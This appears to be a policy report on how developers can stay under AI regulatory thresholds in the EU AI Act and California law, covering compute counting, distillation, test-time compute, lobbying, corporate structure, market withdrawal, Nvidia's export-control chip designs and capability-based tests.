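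In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the parameters, and only those active parameters count in the formula for training compute. A model with 1 trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active at a time, could train on 30 trillion tokens and use only 9 × 10^24 FLOP. The saving in computation is real and the developer has not hidden anything, but it means that a very large model can be below the threshold.

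### What the Commission counts

The AI Act's threshold applies to the "cumulative" compute used in training. Under the guidelines, providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, apart from some listed exceptions.

| Activity | Counted? |
|---|---|
| The main training run and the provider's later fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating synthetic training data that stays private, including samples the provider discards | Yes |
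| Training other models whose parameters the new model reuses | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | No |
| Training reward models and other auxiliary models | No |
| Evaluations, safety tests and failed experiments | No |

A provider has to keep a running total of training compute for as long as the model is in use. In the example above, the further 10% would count whether the provider used it before or after release.

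The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them, so a provider that counts compute differently is taking a risk. The Commission may have updated them. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives two different dates in 2026 for guidelines on the same subject, but it mentions no change to the counting rules.

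### When another company does the further training

The Commission treats later development by the provider, or by a contractor on its behalf, as part of the same model. Any other company that modifies the model becomes the provider of the modified version only if it changes the model significantly. As a guide, the Commission asks whether the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

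A third of the hypothetical model's 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP is 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The number of parameters usually stays the same, so this is roughly the compute needed to train on another 2.7 trillion tokens.

| Who trains the model further | Extra compute | Total | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original provider | 10% | 1.06 × 10^25 | The model enters the tier |
| Another company | 10% | 1.06 × 10^25 | The company does not become a provider |
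| Another company | 40% | 1.34 × 10^25 | The company becomes a provider, and its model enters the tier |

In the middle case, a model built using more than 10^25 FLOP may be on the market even though no one was required to notify the Commission. The Commission could still designate it, but would first have to identify it without a notification.

If a company modifying another company's model does not know how much compute the original took and cannot estimate it, the Commission replaces the one-third test with a fixed threshold of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original is in the systemic-risk tier, or 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it is not. For most models, these thresholds are lower than a third of the compute actually used, so a company that wants to modify a model freely has a reason to find out the real figure.

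The Commission chose a third because it expects a modification of that size to change a model's capabilities or risks significantly. It acknowledged that few modifications were that large in 2025. But much smaller ones can matter. According to a post by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind staff, the Chinese company DeepSeek used about a fifth as much compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from its successes, as for pre-training its base model. The model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71%. Another company could have done the same training on someone else's model and stayed well under the one-third threshold.

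### Four gaps in compute thresholds

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four techniques that raise a model's capabilities without a proportional increase in its counted compute. It compares the EU AI Act with two American texts, Executive Order 14110 and California's SB 1047. The American texts are not in force, so their gaps matter now only if current laws share them.

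Under California's SB 53, developers cannot stay below the threshold of 10^26 operations by shifting compute from the original training run to later stages. The law explicitly counts the original run together with any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies.

**Fine-tuning.** After the main training run, developers usually fine-tune a model by training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen data set. The executive order did not specify whether this counted. Pistillo and Villalobos read SB 1047 as counting fine-tuning only if the model was already above 10^26 operations. On that reading, a developer could have trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, fine-tuned it with another 5 × 10^25, and stayed outside the law with a total of 1.4 × 10^26.

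They did not want regulators to count all fine-tuning, because it typically took less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training and thousands of small developers did it. They looked instead for the smallest amount that would measurably improve a model's general capabilities. In the scaling data they used, a model's error in predicting text falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15. To reduce the error by 2%, enough to be statistically detectable, a developer has to multiply its compute by:

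0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

They rounded this up and proposed that fine-tuning should count once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute.

That proposal is outdated because its formula describes continued ordinary pre-training, and reasoning training improves capability far more per operation. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI used less than 10% extra compute to turn GPT-4o into its reasoning model o1, so a 15% rule would have counted none of that training. The score on a test of graduate-level science questions rose from 48% to 77%, partly because o1 also spends longer on each answer.

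The EU and California avoid the problem by counting all of the developer's own fine-tuning. A 15% exemption would weaken their rules. The EU's remaining gap is its one-third allowance for other companies.

### Distillation

In distillation, developers train a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. These outputs are either text or the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token. The probabilities contain more information than the text alone, so the student learns faster than it would from ordinary data.

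Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a developer can match a model's capabilities with up to ten times less compute by reusing an existing model. They include two related techniques from reinforcement learning. In one, a new model matched the performance of one trained from scratch in 9.58 times fewer steps.

The estimate of a tenfold saving is probably too high for language models. It relies partly on student models that are about a tenth the size of their teachers, but a smaller student is not necessarily as capable as its teacher. The paper's most direct comparison, between distilled and ordinary models with the same performance, shows a saving of 60%, or a factor of 2.5.

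Neither the executive order nor the AI Act addressed distillation. The Commission has since done so in its guidelines, and decided not to count the teacher's training. It does count the compute that the teacher uses to write private training data, which can be substantial. Suppose that a student with 100 billion parameters trains on 8 trillion tokens, using 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP. If a teacher with 500 billion parameters writes all of those tokens, at two operations per parameter per token, it uses:

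2 × (500 × 10^9) × (8 × 10^12) = 8 × 10^24 FLOP

The total is then 1.28 × 10^25, which puts the student in the tier. If the teacher generates only 1 trillion of the tokens, the total is 5.8 × 10^24 and the student stays out. Distillation therefore helps developers stay under the threshold mainly when they use the teacher sparingly.

A second rule may cover companies that distill their own models. The Commission says it is hard to tell where one model ends and another begins when a provider uses techniques such as distillation, and it will treat a provider's later development of a model as the same model. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, infers that smaller variants of a general-purpose model still count as general-purpose models. If the same reasoning applies to the systemic-risk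 tier, a student model inherits its teacher's status. That is hard to reconcile with leaving the teacher's training compute out of the student's total, and providers will not know which rule applies until the Commission or a court decides a case.

A developer might try to avoid the question by never selling the teacher model in the EU. Harned described this route in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* while SB 1047 was pending. He said it might fail because the EU AI Act covers any model whose capabilities match those of the most advanced models, so a capable enough student belongs in the tier whatever its compute. Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act can apply to models a company never releases publicly, so keeping the teacher in-house may not help either.

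Distillation is less useful for avoiding designation under California's SB 53 when a company trains its own teacher model, because the law classifies companies. A company that trains a teacher with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer even if it releases only the student model. A company that distills someone else's teacher would probably not be one.

Pistillo and Villalobos proposed two fixes. Regulators could put a student model in the tier whenever its teacher is above the threshold, or they could set a threshold ten times lower for models that reuse others (10^24 FLOP in the EU). The first is better targeted because it depends on how capable the teacher is, whereas the lower threshold would also catch students of ordinary teachers. At the hypothetical chip prices used earlier for the EU threshold, 10^24 FLOP costs only about $1.4 million, so the lower threshold would make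 many more small developers comply.

### Expanding and combining models

A developer can also enlarge a model it has already trained by adding new parameters, setting some of them from the old ones, and continuing training. The larger model learns faster than one trained from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos found estimates of the compute saved ranging from 20% to 76%.

A developer that expands a smaller model into a larger one might leave out the compute used to train the smaller model. The executive order was unclear about whether this was allowed, and SB 1047 would have allowed it unless the smaller model was already above the threshold. The EU guidelines rule it out by counting the training of any parameters that the new model reuses. SB 53 probably rules it out too, since an expansion seems to be a material modification.

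Even honest counting leaves another gap. Because expansion saves compute, an expanded model may be more capable than a model trained from scratch with the same total. Pistillo and Villalobos would lower the EU threshold for expanded models to 5 × 10^24, or to 2 × 10^24 to allow for the largest savings.

This patch is hard to justify. Better data or a better training algorithm can save just as much compute, and Erben and colleagues call it impractical to write a specific rule for each technique, because new ones may appear in less than a year. If training becomes more efficient in general, lowering the threshold for everyone is simpler than setting a separate one for every improvement.

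**Combining models.** Developers can also build one model from the parameters of several others. If a developer combines ten models that each took 2 × 10^24 FLOP, the total is 2 × 10^25, but none of the ten is near the threshold. Erben and colleagues suggested counting only the largest component when a developer combines models into a mixture of experts, arguing that the combined model mostly uses abilities its components already have. They conceded that this rule could help developers hide compute, but saw no evidence that the practice would become common.

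The Commission counts the compute used to train every component of a merged model, which makes the rule harder to manipulate. But two merged models count for twice as much compute as one without being twice as capable, so the rule could discourage a useful technique. It could also put some unremarkable models in the tier, though their providers can try to rebut the presumption.

### Synthetic data and reward models

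When the EU drafted the AI Act, pre-training accounted for 90–99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI. Developers now use much more compute in other stages, and regulators have trouble counting some of it.

Training on synthetic data can reduce a model's counted compute if the rule leaves out the compute used to generate that data. The executive order did not count it, but the AI Act does. Microsoft trained phi-4 largely on text that other models generated, and Epoch AI estimates that generating this text took about 25% as much compute as pre-training. Epoch AI describes phi-4 as an extreme case.

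But the developer often cannot know the figure. Microsoft used OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose size OpenAI has not disclosed. Another data set, UltraFeedback, contains answers from 17 models. Developers also filter what they generate, so a thousand examples might have required a thousand attempts or a hundred thousand. The Commission counts every attempt, which is the right rule in principle, but perhaps only the company that generated the data can apply it.

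Erben and colleagues would mostly not count the compute used to generate synthetic data that other developers could reuse, treating it like any other data set. The Commission exempts this compute only if the data is publicly accessible, because providers may be unable to tell such data apart from other text online. This exemption may create a loophole. Suppose a developer spends 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP on training and 2 × 10^24 on generating data. Its total is 1.05 × 10^25 if it keeps the data private and 8.5 × 10^24 if it publishes the data. Publishing would give the data to competitors, so few developers are likely to do it just to avoid the tier, but an open-source developer that already planned to publish would give up nothing extra.

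The boundary between generating data and training on it matters most in reinforcement learning. Erben and colleagues calculate that AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search for each move and only about 10^11 to learn from it. A count that left out the search would have missed more than 99% of the compute. Modern language models do something similar when they try a problem many times and learn from the best attempts. The Commission's rule on private synthetic data should cover all those attempts, including the unsuccessful ones.

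The EU guidelines exempt the compute used to train a reward model, which scores another model's answers during reinforcement learning. A developer could therefore use a lot of compute to train one without bringing its main model any closer to the threshold. The quality of the scores affects what the main model learns. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's researchers partly credited a "universal verifier", a type of reward model, for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

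The practical case for the exemption is that a developer may use one reward model to train many others, and nobody knows how to divide its compute among them or how much each gained from it. But as developers use more reinforcement learning, the exemption will cover more of the work that makes models capable.

### More computation at the time of use

A model can also use more compute each time it answers, either by reasoning at length first or by writing hundreds of answers and selecting the best. Pistillo and Villalobos report that on one coding benchmark, generating 1,000 times as much output improved results as much as increasing training compute more than a hundredfold.

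One estimate is that, for most tasks, developers can cut training compute by about 99% without losing capability if they use 100 to 1,000 times more compute per request. Beyond that, the benefits level off. They continue for longer in mathematics and coding, where a developer could cut training compute by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 by using 100,000 to a million times more compute per request.

None of the three texts they examined counted this compute, and neither do the EU guidelines or SB 53. This is the widest of the four gaps and the only one that no current law has narrowed.

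One proposal would convert the extra compute a model uses per request into an equivalent amount of training compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses 1,000 times the normal amount per request would then count as if it had taken 10^26. But the customer often decides how long a model works on a problem, so the same model could be outside the tier for one customer and inside it for another, and its developer might not know in advance. Erben and colleagues therefore consider computation by customers outside the scope of a threshold for developers.

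Cost limits this technique in ordinary products. If a normal answer costs a tenth of a cent, one that takes 1,000 times as much compute costs $1, which is too much for casual questions. But the tier is meant to prevent rare and very harmful events, such as a major cyberattack. The high price does little to reduce that risk, because an attacker might gladly pay $1 or even $1,000 for one good answer.

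Tools can also make a model more capable without extra training. Epoch AI points out that Anthropic's Claude Code makes the underlying model much better at programming by giving it access to files and other software. To account for tools and longer reasoning, regulators would have to test what the whole system can do.

### How much the gaps matter

The table below applies Pistillo and Villalobos's estimates to the hypothetical model with 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The last column shows the compute a developer would need to reach the same capability by conventional training.

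| Technique | Estimated saving | Equivalent conventional training |
|---|---|---|
| Model expansion | 20–76% | 1.2–4 × 10^25 |
| Distillation, direct comparison | 60% | 2.4 × 10^25 |
| Distillation, upper estimate | 90% | 9.6 × 10^25 |
| 100–1,000 times more compute per request | 99% | 9.6 × 10^26 |

These figures are rough. Many come from small, old models, and Pistillo and Villalobos say most of the experiments were not designed to measure savings. The techniques may save less on large models, and a developer that uses several at once can't simply multiply the savings.

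Developers have good commercial reasons to use the same techniques, which is the main objection to worrying about these gaps. They distill models because smaller ones are faster and cheaper to run. Meta, for example, trained smaller versions of Llama 4 with help from a larger model, Behemoth. Erben and colleagues add that when training becomes more efficient, developers have tended to build larger models rather than spend less.

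The most advanced models are also too far above the EU threshold for most of these techniques to bring them below it. In 2024, training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took almost four times the threshold amount. A developer planning a newer model at 5 × 10^26 FLOP would have to cut its training compute by 98% to avoid the tier, which is more than the upper estimate for distillation. Only using more computation when the model runs could save that much, and each answer would then need at least 100 times more computation. Epoch AI expects new capabilities to keep appearing first in the models trained with the most compute.

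This objection is right about frontier models, which suggests that deliberate avoidance is most likely among developers whose models would otherwise end up slightly above 10^25 FLOP. Open-source developers have the most to gain, because they lose their exemptions when a model enters the tier. A large company gains less by keeping a small model out of the tier, since it already has staff and procedures for its larger ones.

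The gaps matter even when developers only want to save money, because a distilled model poses the same risks whatever its developer's motive. Thresholds can also strengthen the incentive to use less compute. Erben and colleagues warn that thresholds favor techniques that need little compute, and may discourage research into compute-intensive ones that would prove useful later.

### Evidence of clustering below the threshold

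It is unclear whether developers are already stopping just below 10^25 FLOP, and the available evidence is indirect. Pistillo and Villalobos counted around 20 models above the threshold at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI had identified more than 30 by June 2025. Many developers were evidently willing to cross the threshold shortly before the rules took effect, but these counts do not show how many others held back.

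Researchers could test whether developers keep counted training compute below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by adapting the method they use for banks. They would count the models trained with, say, 5 × 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP and those trained with 1 to 2 × 10^25, then compare the ratio of the two counts with the ratio before the EU agreed on the threshold. They would also need to rule out other causes, because developers may choose round compute budgets or use all the chips they have.

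Errors in outside estimates of training compute would blur a real cluster of models just below the threshold into a gentle bulge on both sides of it. Erben and colleagues cite a finding that estimates from the two methods can differ by a factor of two when some of the inputs are guesses. With an error that large, a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP could be estimated at anywhere from 4.5 × 10^24 to 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

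Models with downloadable weights are the best ones to check because anyone can count their parameters. If the developer also publishes the number of training tokens, the size method gives a fairly precise figure for the compute used in the main training run. It would still miss compute used for private synthetic data and later reinforcement learning, so a model that appears to be just under the threshold may be over it.

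## Legal, corporate and product routes around AI thresholds

A developer that wants to avoid the stricter tier without cutting its training compute can argue that its model is an exception, lobby for a higher threshold, split itself into several companies, or keep the model off the EU market. So far there is public evidence only of lobbying. Some developers have kept models from Europeans, but apparently for other reasons. The clearest case of an AI company designing a product to fit under a numerical limit comes from US export controls on chips.

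### Arguing that a model is an exception

Under Article 52 of the EU AI Act, a provider whose model crosses 10^25 FLOP can send the Commission counterarguments with its notification. It must show that the model, "exceptionally", poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. Apple and Microsoft used this kind of argument to keep several services out of the Digital Markets Act.

A provider's most promising argument is that its model is not among the most advanced. In its guidelines, the European Commission asks for benchmark results, or forecasts if training has not finished. It also strongly advises providers to describe the model's size, design, training data and methods, and the tools it is likely to use. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question, as under the Digital Markets Act.

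The Commission will compare the model with the leading models at the time of notification and consider how far its compute exceeds the threshold. If a model took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP when the leading models took 5 × 10^26, about 40 times as much, its provider would have a good case for rebuttal. Providers like this also have the most to gain from stopping just below the threshold, so a workable rebuttal makes doing so less attractive. They still have a reason to stop short, because a developer that stops at 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP avoids the notification as well as the extra duties.

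A provider could instead admit that its model is among the most advanced and argue that it is safe anyway. The Commission will not accept this argument if it rests on existing or planned safeguards. This is sensible, because safeguards can fail and users can remove them from a downloaded model. But it leaves the provider with little to argue, since the Act ties systemic risk to advanced capabilities.

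A provider that files a rebuttal must still meet all the duties of the tier from the moment its model meets the legal condition, and Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision and let it respond. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end on the day it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model later.

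**Reassessment.** A provider whose model the European Commission designated individually under the Annex XIII criteria can ask for a reassessment six months after the designation, and again six months after each refusal. Article 52 requires the request to give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. The article gives no equivalent right to a provider whose model entered the tier by crossing the compute threshold, so a model that was at the frontier in 2025 may stay in the tier long after newer ones have overtaken it. FSOC, by contrast, has to re-evaluate every designation at least once a year.

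There is no public record of a provider trying to rebut the presumption or asking for a reassessment. Some may have done so privately, since Article 52 does not require the Commission to publish providers' arguments.

### Asking for a higher threshold

*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a 2025 submission in the German parliament's lobby register, asked the EU to raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, ideally before the rules took effect that August. It called the existing threshold "too blunt" because it caught models less capable than those lawmakers had meant to cover. The submission names no author, but its requests would suit a company that develops its own models and also hosts other people's.

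The Commission partly agreed with this diagnosis. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said in 2025 that "large numbers of models" had probably crossed the threshold, according to Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*. But he added that DeepSeek had shown developers could reach frontier capabilities with less compute. He concluded that the threshold should change over time and that the Commission should add measures of capability, but he did not say whether the threshold should rise or fall.

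DeepSeek's V3 model shows why the direction is hard to choose. It has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, that took:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is a third of the current threshold and about a thirtieth of the proposed one. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, thought raising the threshold would fit the EU's promise to cut red tape, while lowering it would recognize what DeepSeek had achieved. The firm also thought the Commission would probably consider designating a model as popular as DeepSeek's regardless of how much compute it used.

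The submission is right that a fixed threshold catches more and more ordinary models. But a threshold that is too low is easier to correct than one that is too high, because the provider of an unremarkable model above the threshold knows about the problem and can file a rebuttal, whereas the Commission has to find a dangerous model below it and build a case. The main counterargument is that rebuttals cost money and the duties apply while they are pending, which is hardest on small providers.

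The submission made several other requests. The table compares four of them with the guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025.

| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| Raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP | Not granted; it was still 10^25 in July 2026 |
| Stop counting compute used to generate synthetic data | Granted only for publicly accessible data |
| Let providers choose a capability test instead of the compute threshold | Not granted, though providers can use capability evidence in a rebuttal |
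| Stop adding a small modification by another company to the original model's compute | Granted in effect, through the one-third test |

The Commission consulted many groups, so this does not show that the submission caused any of the changes.

The fourth request included a warning from industry to regulators that counting every modification could lead companies to skip "minor safety modifications" to stay below the threshold. The one-third test removes that incentive for companies that modify someone else's model.

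The third request would have been the easiest to exploit, because each provider would have chosen whichever test, compute or capability, kept its model out of the higher-risk tier.

### Splitting the company

The American state laws put a company in the heaviest tier only if it has trained a frontier model and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A developer might therefore try to avoid the revenue test by putting its research in one company and its sales in another. No developer is known to have done this, and the wording of California's SB 53 makes it difficult.

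California combines the revenue of a developer and its affiliates. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it, directly or through intermediaries. Zions left its tier by changing its legal form, but splitting a developer into two companies would not help if the same owner controlled both.

| Structure | Revenue that counts for the developer |
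|---|---|
| A parent owns a research company and a sales company | All of it |
| One founder controls both companies directly | All of it |
| An independent company sells the model and pays the developer a fee | The developer's own revenue, including the fee |
| A large company owns a minority stake in the developer without controlling it | Only the developer's own revenue |

The third structure could work in theory, because an independent seller that trains nothing is not a frontier developer. But the developer still has to pay for its research. If the research costs $2 billion a year and the seller's fees cover it, the developer's revenue is four times the limit. To stay below the limit, the developer would have to raise most of the money from investors, whose investments are not revenue, without giving any of them control.

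Many AI start-ups are in that position anyway before they have much to sell. An established company with $10 billion in revenue could get there only by giving most of its income to a company it did not control, which would cost far more than complying.

Disputes are most likely over what counts as control. An investor with 51% of the votes clearly has control, but it is unclear whether an investor with 30%, two board seats and the exclusive right to sell the developer's models does. A developer could structure an investment to exploit that uncertainty.

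The law's revenue test also covers fast-growing companies only after a delay. If a developer launched its first product in January 2027 and earned $3 billion that year, it would not meet the test until January 2028. Until then, it would not have to publish a safety framework, although it would still have to report serious incidents.

### Keeping a model out of the EU

The EU's rules apply to providers that place a model on the EU market, which means supplying it there for the first time as part of a commercial activity. The rules apply whether or not customers pay, and wherever the provider is based. The European Commission's examples of placing a model on the market include offering it for download, through a cloud service, inside a chatbot or app, or as a copy on a customer's own computers.

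A developer outside the EU can also lose control of whether its model reaches the EU market. Suppose an American developer supplies a model to another American company, which builds it into a product sold in the EU. The Commission treats the developer as the model's provider unless the developer has excluded the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including for products that other companies build. If the developer has done so, the company selling the product becomes the model's provider.

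Under this rule, someone is always responsible, but it may be a much weaker firm than the original developer. The seller would have to assess and protect a model it did not train and might not fully understand. If its turnover were below €500 million, the maximum fine would be €15 million, even if the original developer earned billions.

Meta has come close to using this route. The license for its Llama 4 models, released in 2025, bars people and companies based in the EU from using the models, except as users of products that contain them. Under the Commission's guidelines, that exception probably makes the exclusion ineffective, because Meta has not ruled out products for the EU market. When Meta first withheld such models in 2024, its main complaint was uncertainty about European privacy law, so the license is not good evidence that it was trying to avoid the AI Act's stricter tier.

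Anthropic's models were also missing from Europe for part of 2026. In May, Bloomberg reported that Commission officials were preparing to ask the company to make its Mythos model available in the EU (*EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model*, 2026). In June, Anthropic halted access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models (Euronews, *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models*, 2026). The next day, the Commission said that it was assessing the effects of a US export-control directive on Anthropic, and that such measures should not discriminate against partners (The News International, *EU commission reviews practical impact of Anthropic decision*, 2026). By September, the EU had gained access to Anthropic's most powerful model (Euronews, *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later*, 2026).

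These delays are well documented, but they seem to have more to do with American policy and Anthropic's own caution than with the AI Act. They also show how hard it would be to prove that a developer had withheld a model to avoid the tier, since the developer could nearly always give another reason.

A model withheld from Europe can still cause harm there. *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, an analysis by the law firm CMS, found it unclear whether the AI Act would apply to a model that was blocked in the EU but used to hack European computers. Downloadable models are even harder to contain. The Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) argues that the Act already formally covers foreign developers, but that its requirement to appoint an EU representative has little effect once people are copying the model's files.

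For most large developers, leaving the EU would cost far more than the tier's extra duties. A developer that gives its model away loses no sales by excluding Europe, and Europeans will probably download the model anyway. So if any developer leaves to avoid the tier, it will most likely be an open-source one, whose model would be the hardest to keep out.

### Using a model only inside the company

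A developer could also keep its best model for its own staff. The Act's exclusion for research and prototyping may cover this at first, but it is less clear how long a company can rely on it.

The European Commission counts internal use as placing a model on the market when the model is essential for providing a product or service to others, or when it affects the rights of people in the EU. A model that decides which European customers may open an account is therefore covered, while one that only helps researchers design the next model probably is not. A teacher model used to train a commercial student model is harder to classify, because the student could not exist in the same form without it.

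Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, examined another argument for excluding internal models. The Act applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the market. It also refers to "putting into service", which can include a company's own use, but it uses that term for AI systems rather than models. A developer could therefore argue that using a model internally does not trigger the Act. Apollo Research finds this unpersuasive because frontier developers normally build their internal models into systems with tools and permissions. No court has decided the question.

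Secrecy is less useful under California's law, because an unreleased model still counts under the compute test. The law also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

### Nvidia's chips for China

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The restrictions were not a risk tier, but they led to the best-documented case of an AI company designing a product to stay within a numerical limit.

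A chip needed a license only if it crossed two thresholds. One was a processing score of 4,800, which multiplies the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 could perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

312 × 16 = 4,992

The other was a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips, which the A100 matched exactly. That speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly share results.

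Nvidia could have avoided the rule by lowering either the chip's processing speed or its connection speed. It kept the processing speed and slowed the connection by a third. It announced the resulting chip, the A800, about a month after the rule, and said that customers could not program it to exceed the limit. In 2023 it did the same to its newer H100 and sold the result as the H800.

| Chip | Processing score | Connection speed (GB/s) | License needed under 2022 rule | License needed under 2023 rule |
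|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |

The H800's processing score was more than three times the limit. The slower connection made large training runs harder, but engineers could partly work around it. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s.

In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the connection speed from the test, so a processing score of 4,800 was enough to require a license. The department also added a measure of performance density, the processing score divided by the chip's area in square millimeters, so that companies could not get around the limit by selling many small, powerful chips. Chips with scores of 2,400 to 4,800 faced lighter controls, unless their density was very low.

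Nvidia then designed the H20, which had a score of 2,368, 1.3% below the lower threshold. Its density was about 2.9, also below the relevant limit of 3.2. But it had more and faster memory than the H100, which made it good at running trained models. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license for the H20 too, citing the chip's memory and connection speeds, which the 2023 thresholds did not cover.

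The 2022 rule was easy to avoid because a chip had to cross both thresholds, so Nvidia could stay under whichever was easier. The American state laws also require a developer to exceed two thresholds, one for compute and one for revenue. The EU's rule is harder to escape because either the compute presumption or a Commission decision is enough. Regulators could see what Nvidia had done by reading the A800's specifications, but many AI developers keep their training compute secret.

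## Capability tests, user counts and company size as alternative triggers

A developer can stay below a compute threshold without building a weaker model, because compute is only a proxy for capability. The thresholds are also becoming outdated. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote that tens of models would probably exceed the EU threshold within months, and that the European Commission had not committed to updating it. Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, cites a projection by Epoch AI that roughly 30 notable models will exceed the American threshold of 10^26 operations by 2027, and more than 200 by 2030.

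Regulators could instead test what a model can do, count its users or measure its developer's size. Apart from the revenue tests in state law, no AI law yet uses any of these as an automatic trigger, so any account of how developers would respond is still a prediction.

### Testing what a model can do

The EU AI Act puts a model in the stricter tier if it matches the most advanced models, but does not say how to test this. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, suggest a method. Theirs is one of six outside studies that the European Commission (2025) published through its Joint Research Centre as scientific advice. The method has four steps:

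1. The regulator chooses a set of benchmarks, which are standard collections of test questions or tasks.
2. It runs many models on them and uses principal component analysis, a statistical technique, to find the weighted combination of results that best captures the differences between models.
3. It picks a reference model that it considers just advanced enough for the tier. That model's score becomes the threshold.
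4. Any model that scores at least as high has high-impact capabilities.

Hobbhahn and colleagues tried this on 33 models with four benchmarks. The analysis gave each benchmark a weight:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-diamond | Difficult science | 3.27 |
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 2.60 |
| MATH-level-5 | Mathematics | 2.30 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 1.98 |

To score a model, the regulator writes each result as a share between 0 and 1, multiplies it by its weight, adds up the four products and subtracts 5.25.

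The reference model was OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 0.99. The next table compares the outcome with the EU's compute threshold for two models whose training compute is roughly known.

| Model | Training compute | In the tier by compute? | Test score | In the tier by capability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | About 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | No | 1.83 | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Almost 4 × 10^25 FLOP | Yes | 0.52 | No |

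The two triggers produce opposite results for both models. The test also reflects reasoning done at the time of use. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that existing compute thresholds ignore this reasoning. OpenAI's small reasoning models o3-mini and o1-mini ranked first and third among the 33 models.

Which models fall in the tier depends heavily on the reference model. Hobbhahn and colleagues chose GPT-4o only as an illustration, and said that by July 2025 a stronger model such as OpenAI's o1 would have been more realistic. If the regulator had used o1-preview, which scored 2.79, DeepSeek-V3 would also have been outside the tier. Companies would therefore have good reason to lobby over the choice of reference model.

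### Keeping the tests current

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose dropping a benchmark once the top three models score within one percentage point of the maximum, and revising the benchmarks and the threshold every six months. They say HumanEval may already have been saturated in May 2025.

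They thought MMLU-Pro might soon follow. The one-point rule could also retire a benchmark too late. Suppose the three best models all score 97% on a benchmark because its answer key is wrong for the other 3% of questions. The benchmark can no longer distinguish between them, but the rule would keep it in use because they are still three points from the maximum. Hobbhahn and colleagues would let the regulator lower the maximum in such cases.

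Regular updates would let older models leave the tier as newer ones overtook them, which the compute threshold does not allow. This would keep the tier small, but it could also drop models that are still capable of helping someone plan an attack.

Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, propose a design that should cope better with saturation. They wanted to decide whether a model is general-purpose at all, but a regulator could use a similar scale to measure how advanced it is. They rate each question by how much it demands of four abilities:

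- finding relevant information
- understanding and expressing ideas
- learning and abstraction
- quantitative and logical reasoning

A model's ability in each area is the difficulty level at which it succeeds half the time. When questions become too easy, the regulator can replace them and keep the same scale.

Ideally, each level would mark a tenfold drop in the share of people who can answer a question, so about 1 person in 1,000 could answer one at level 3. Checking level 5 directly would mean testing around 100,000 people, so Burden and colleagues would extrapolate from easier questions instead. This makes the scale least certain for the most capable models.

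The results suggest that a compute threshold can miss capable models. A 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 averaged 4.13 across the abilities tested, compared with 3.90 for GPT-4o and 3.73 for Llama 3.1 405B.

How the regulator combines scores for the four abilities affects how easy the test is to manipulate. If a model had to pass in every area, a provider could keep it out of the tier by weakening it in one. With a simple average, strong scores elsewhere would partly make up for the weak one. Burden and colleagues found that the choice of average made little difference for current models, but providers had not weakened those models to fail the test.

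### Deliberate underperformance

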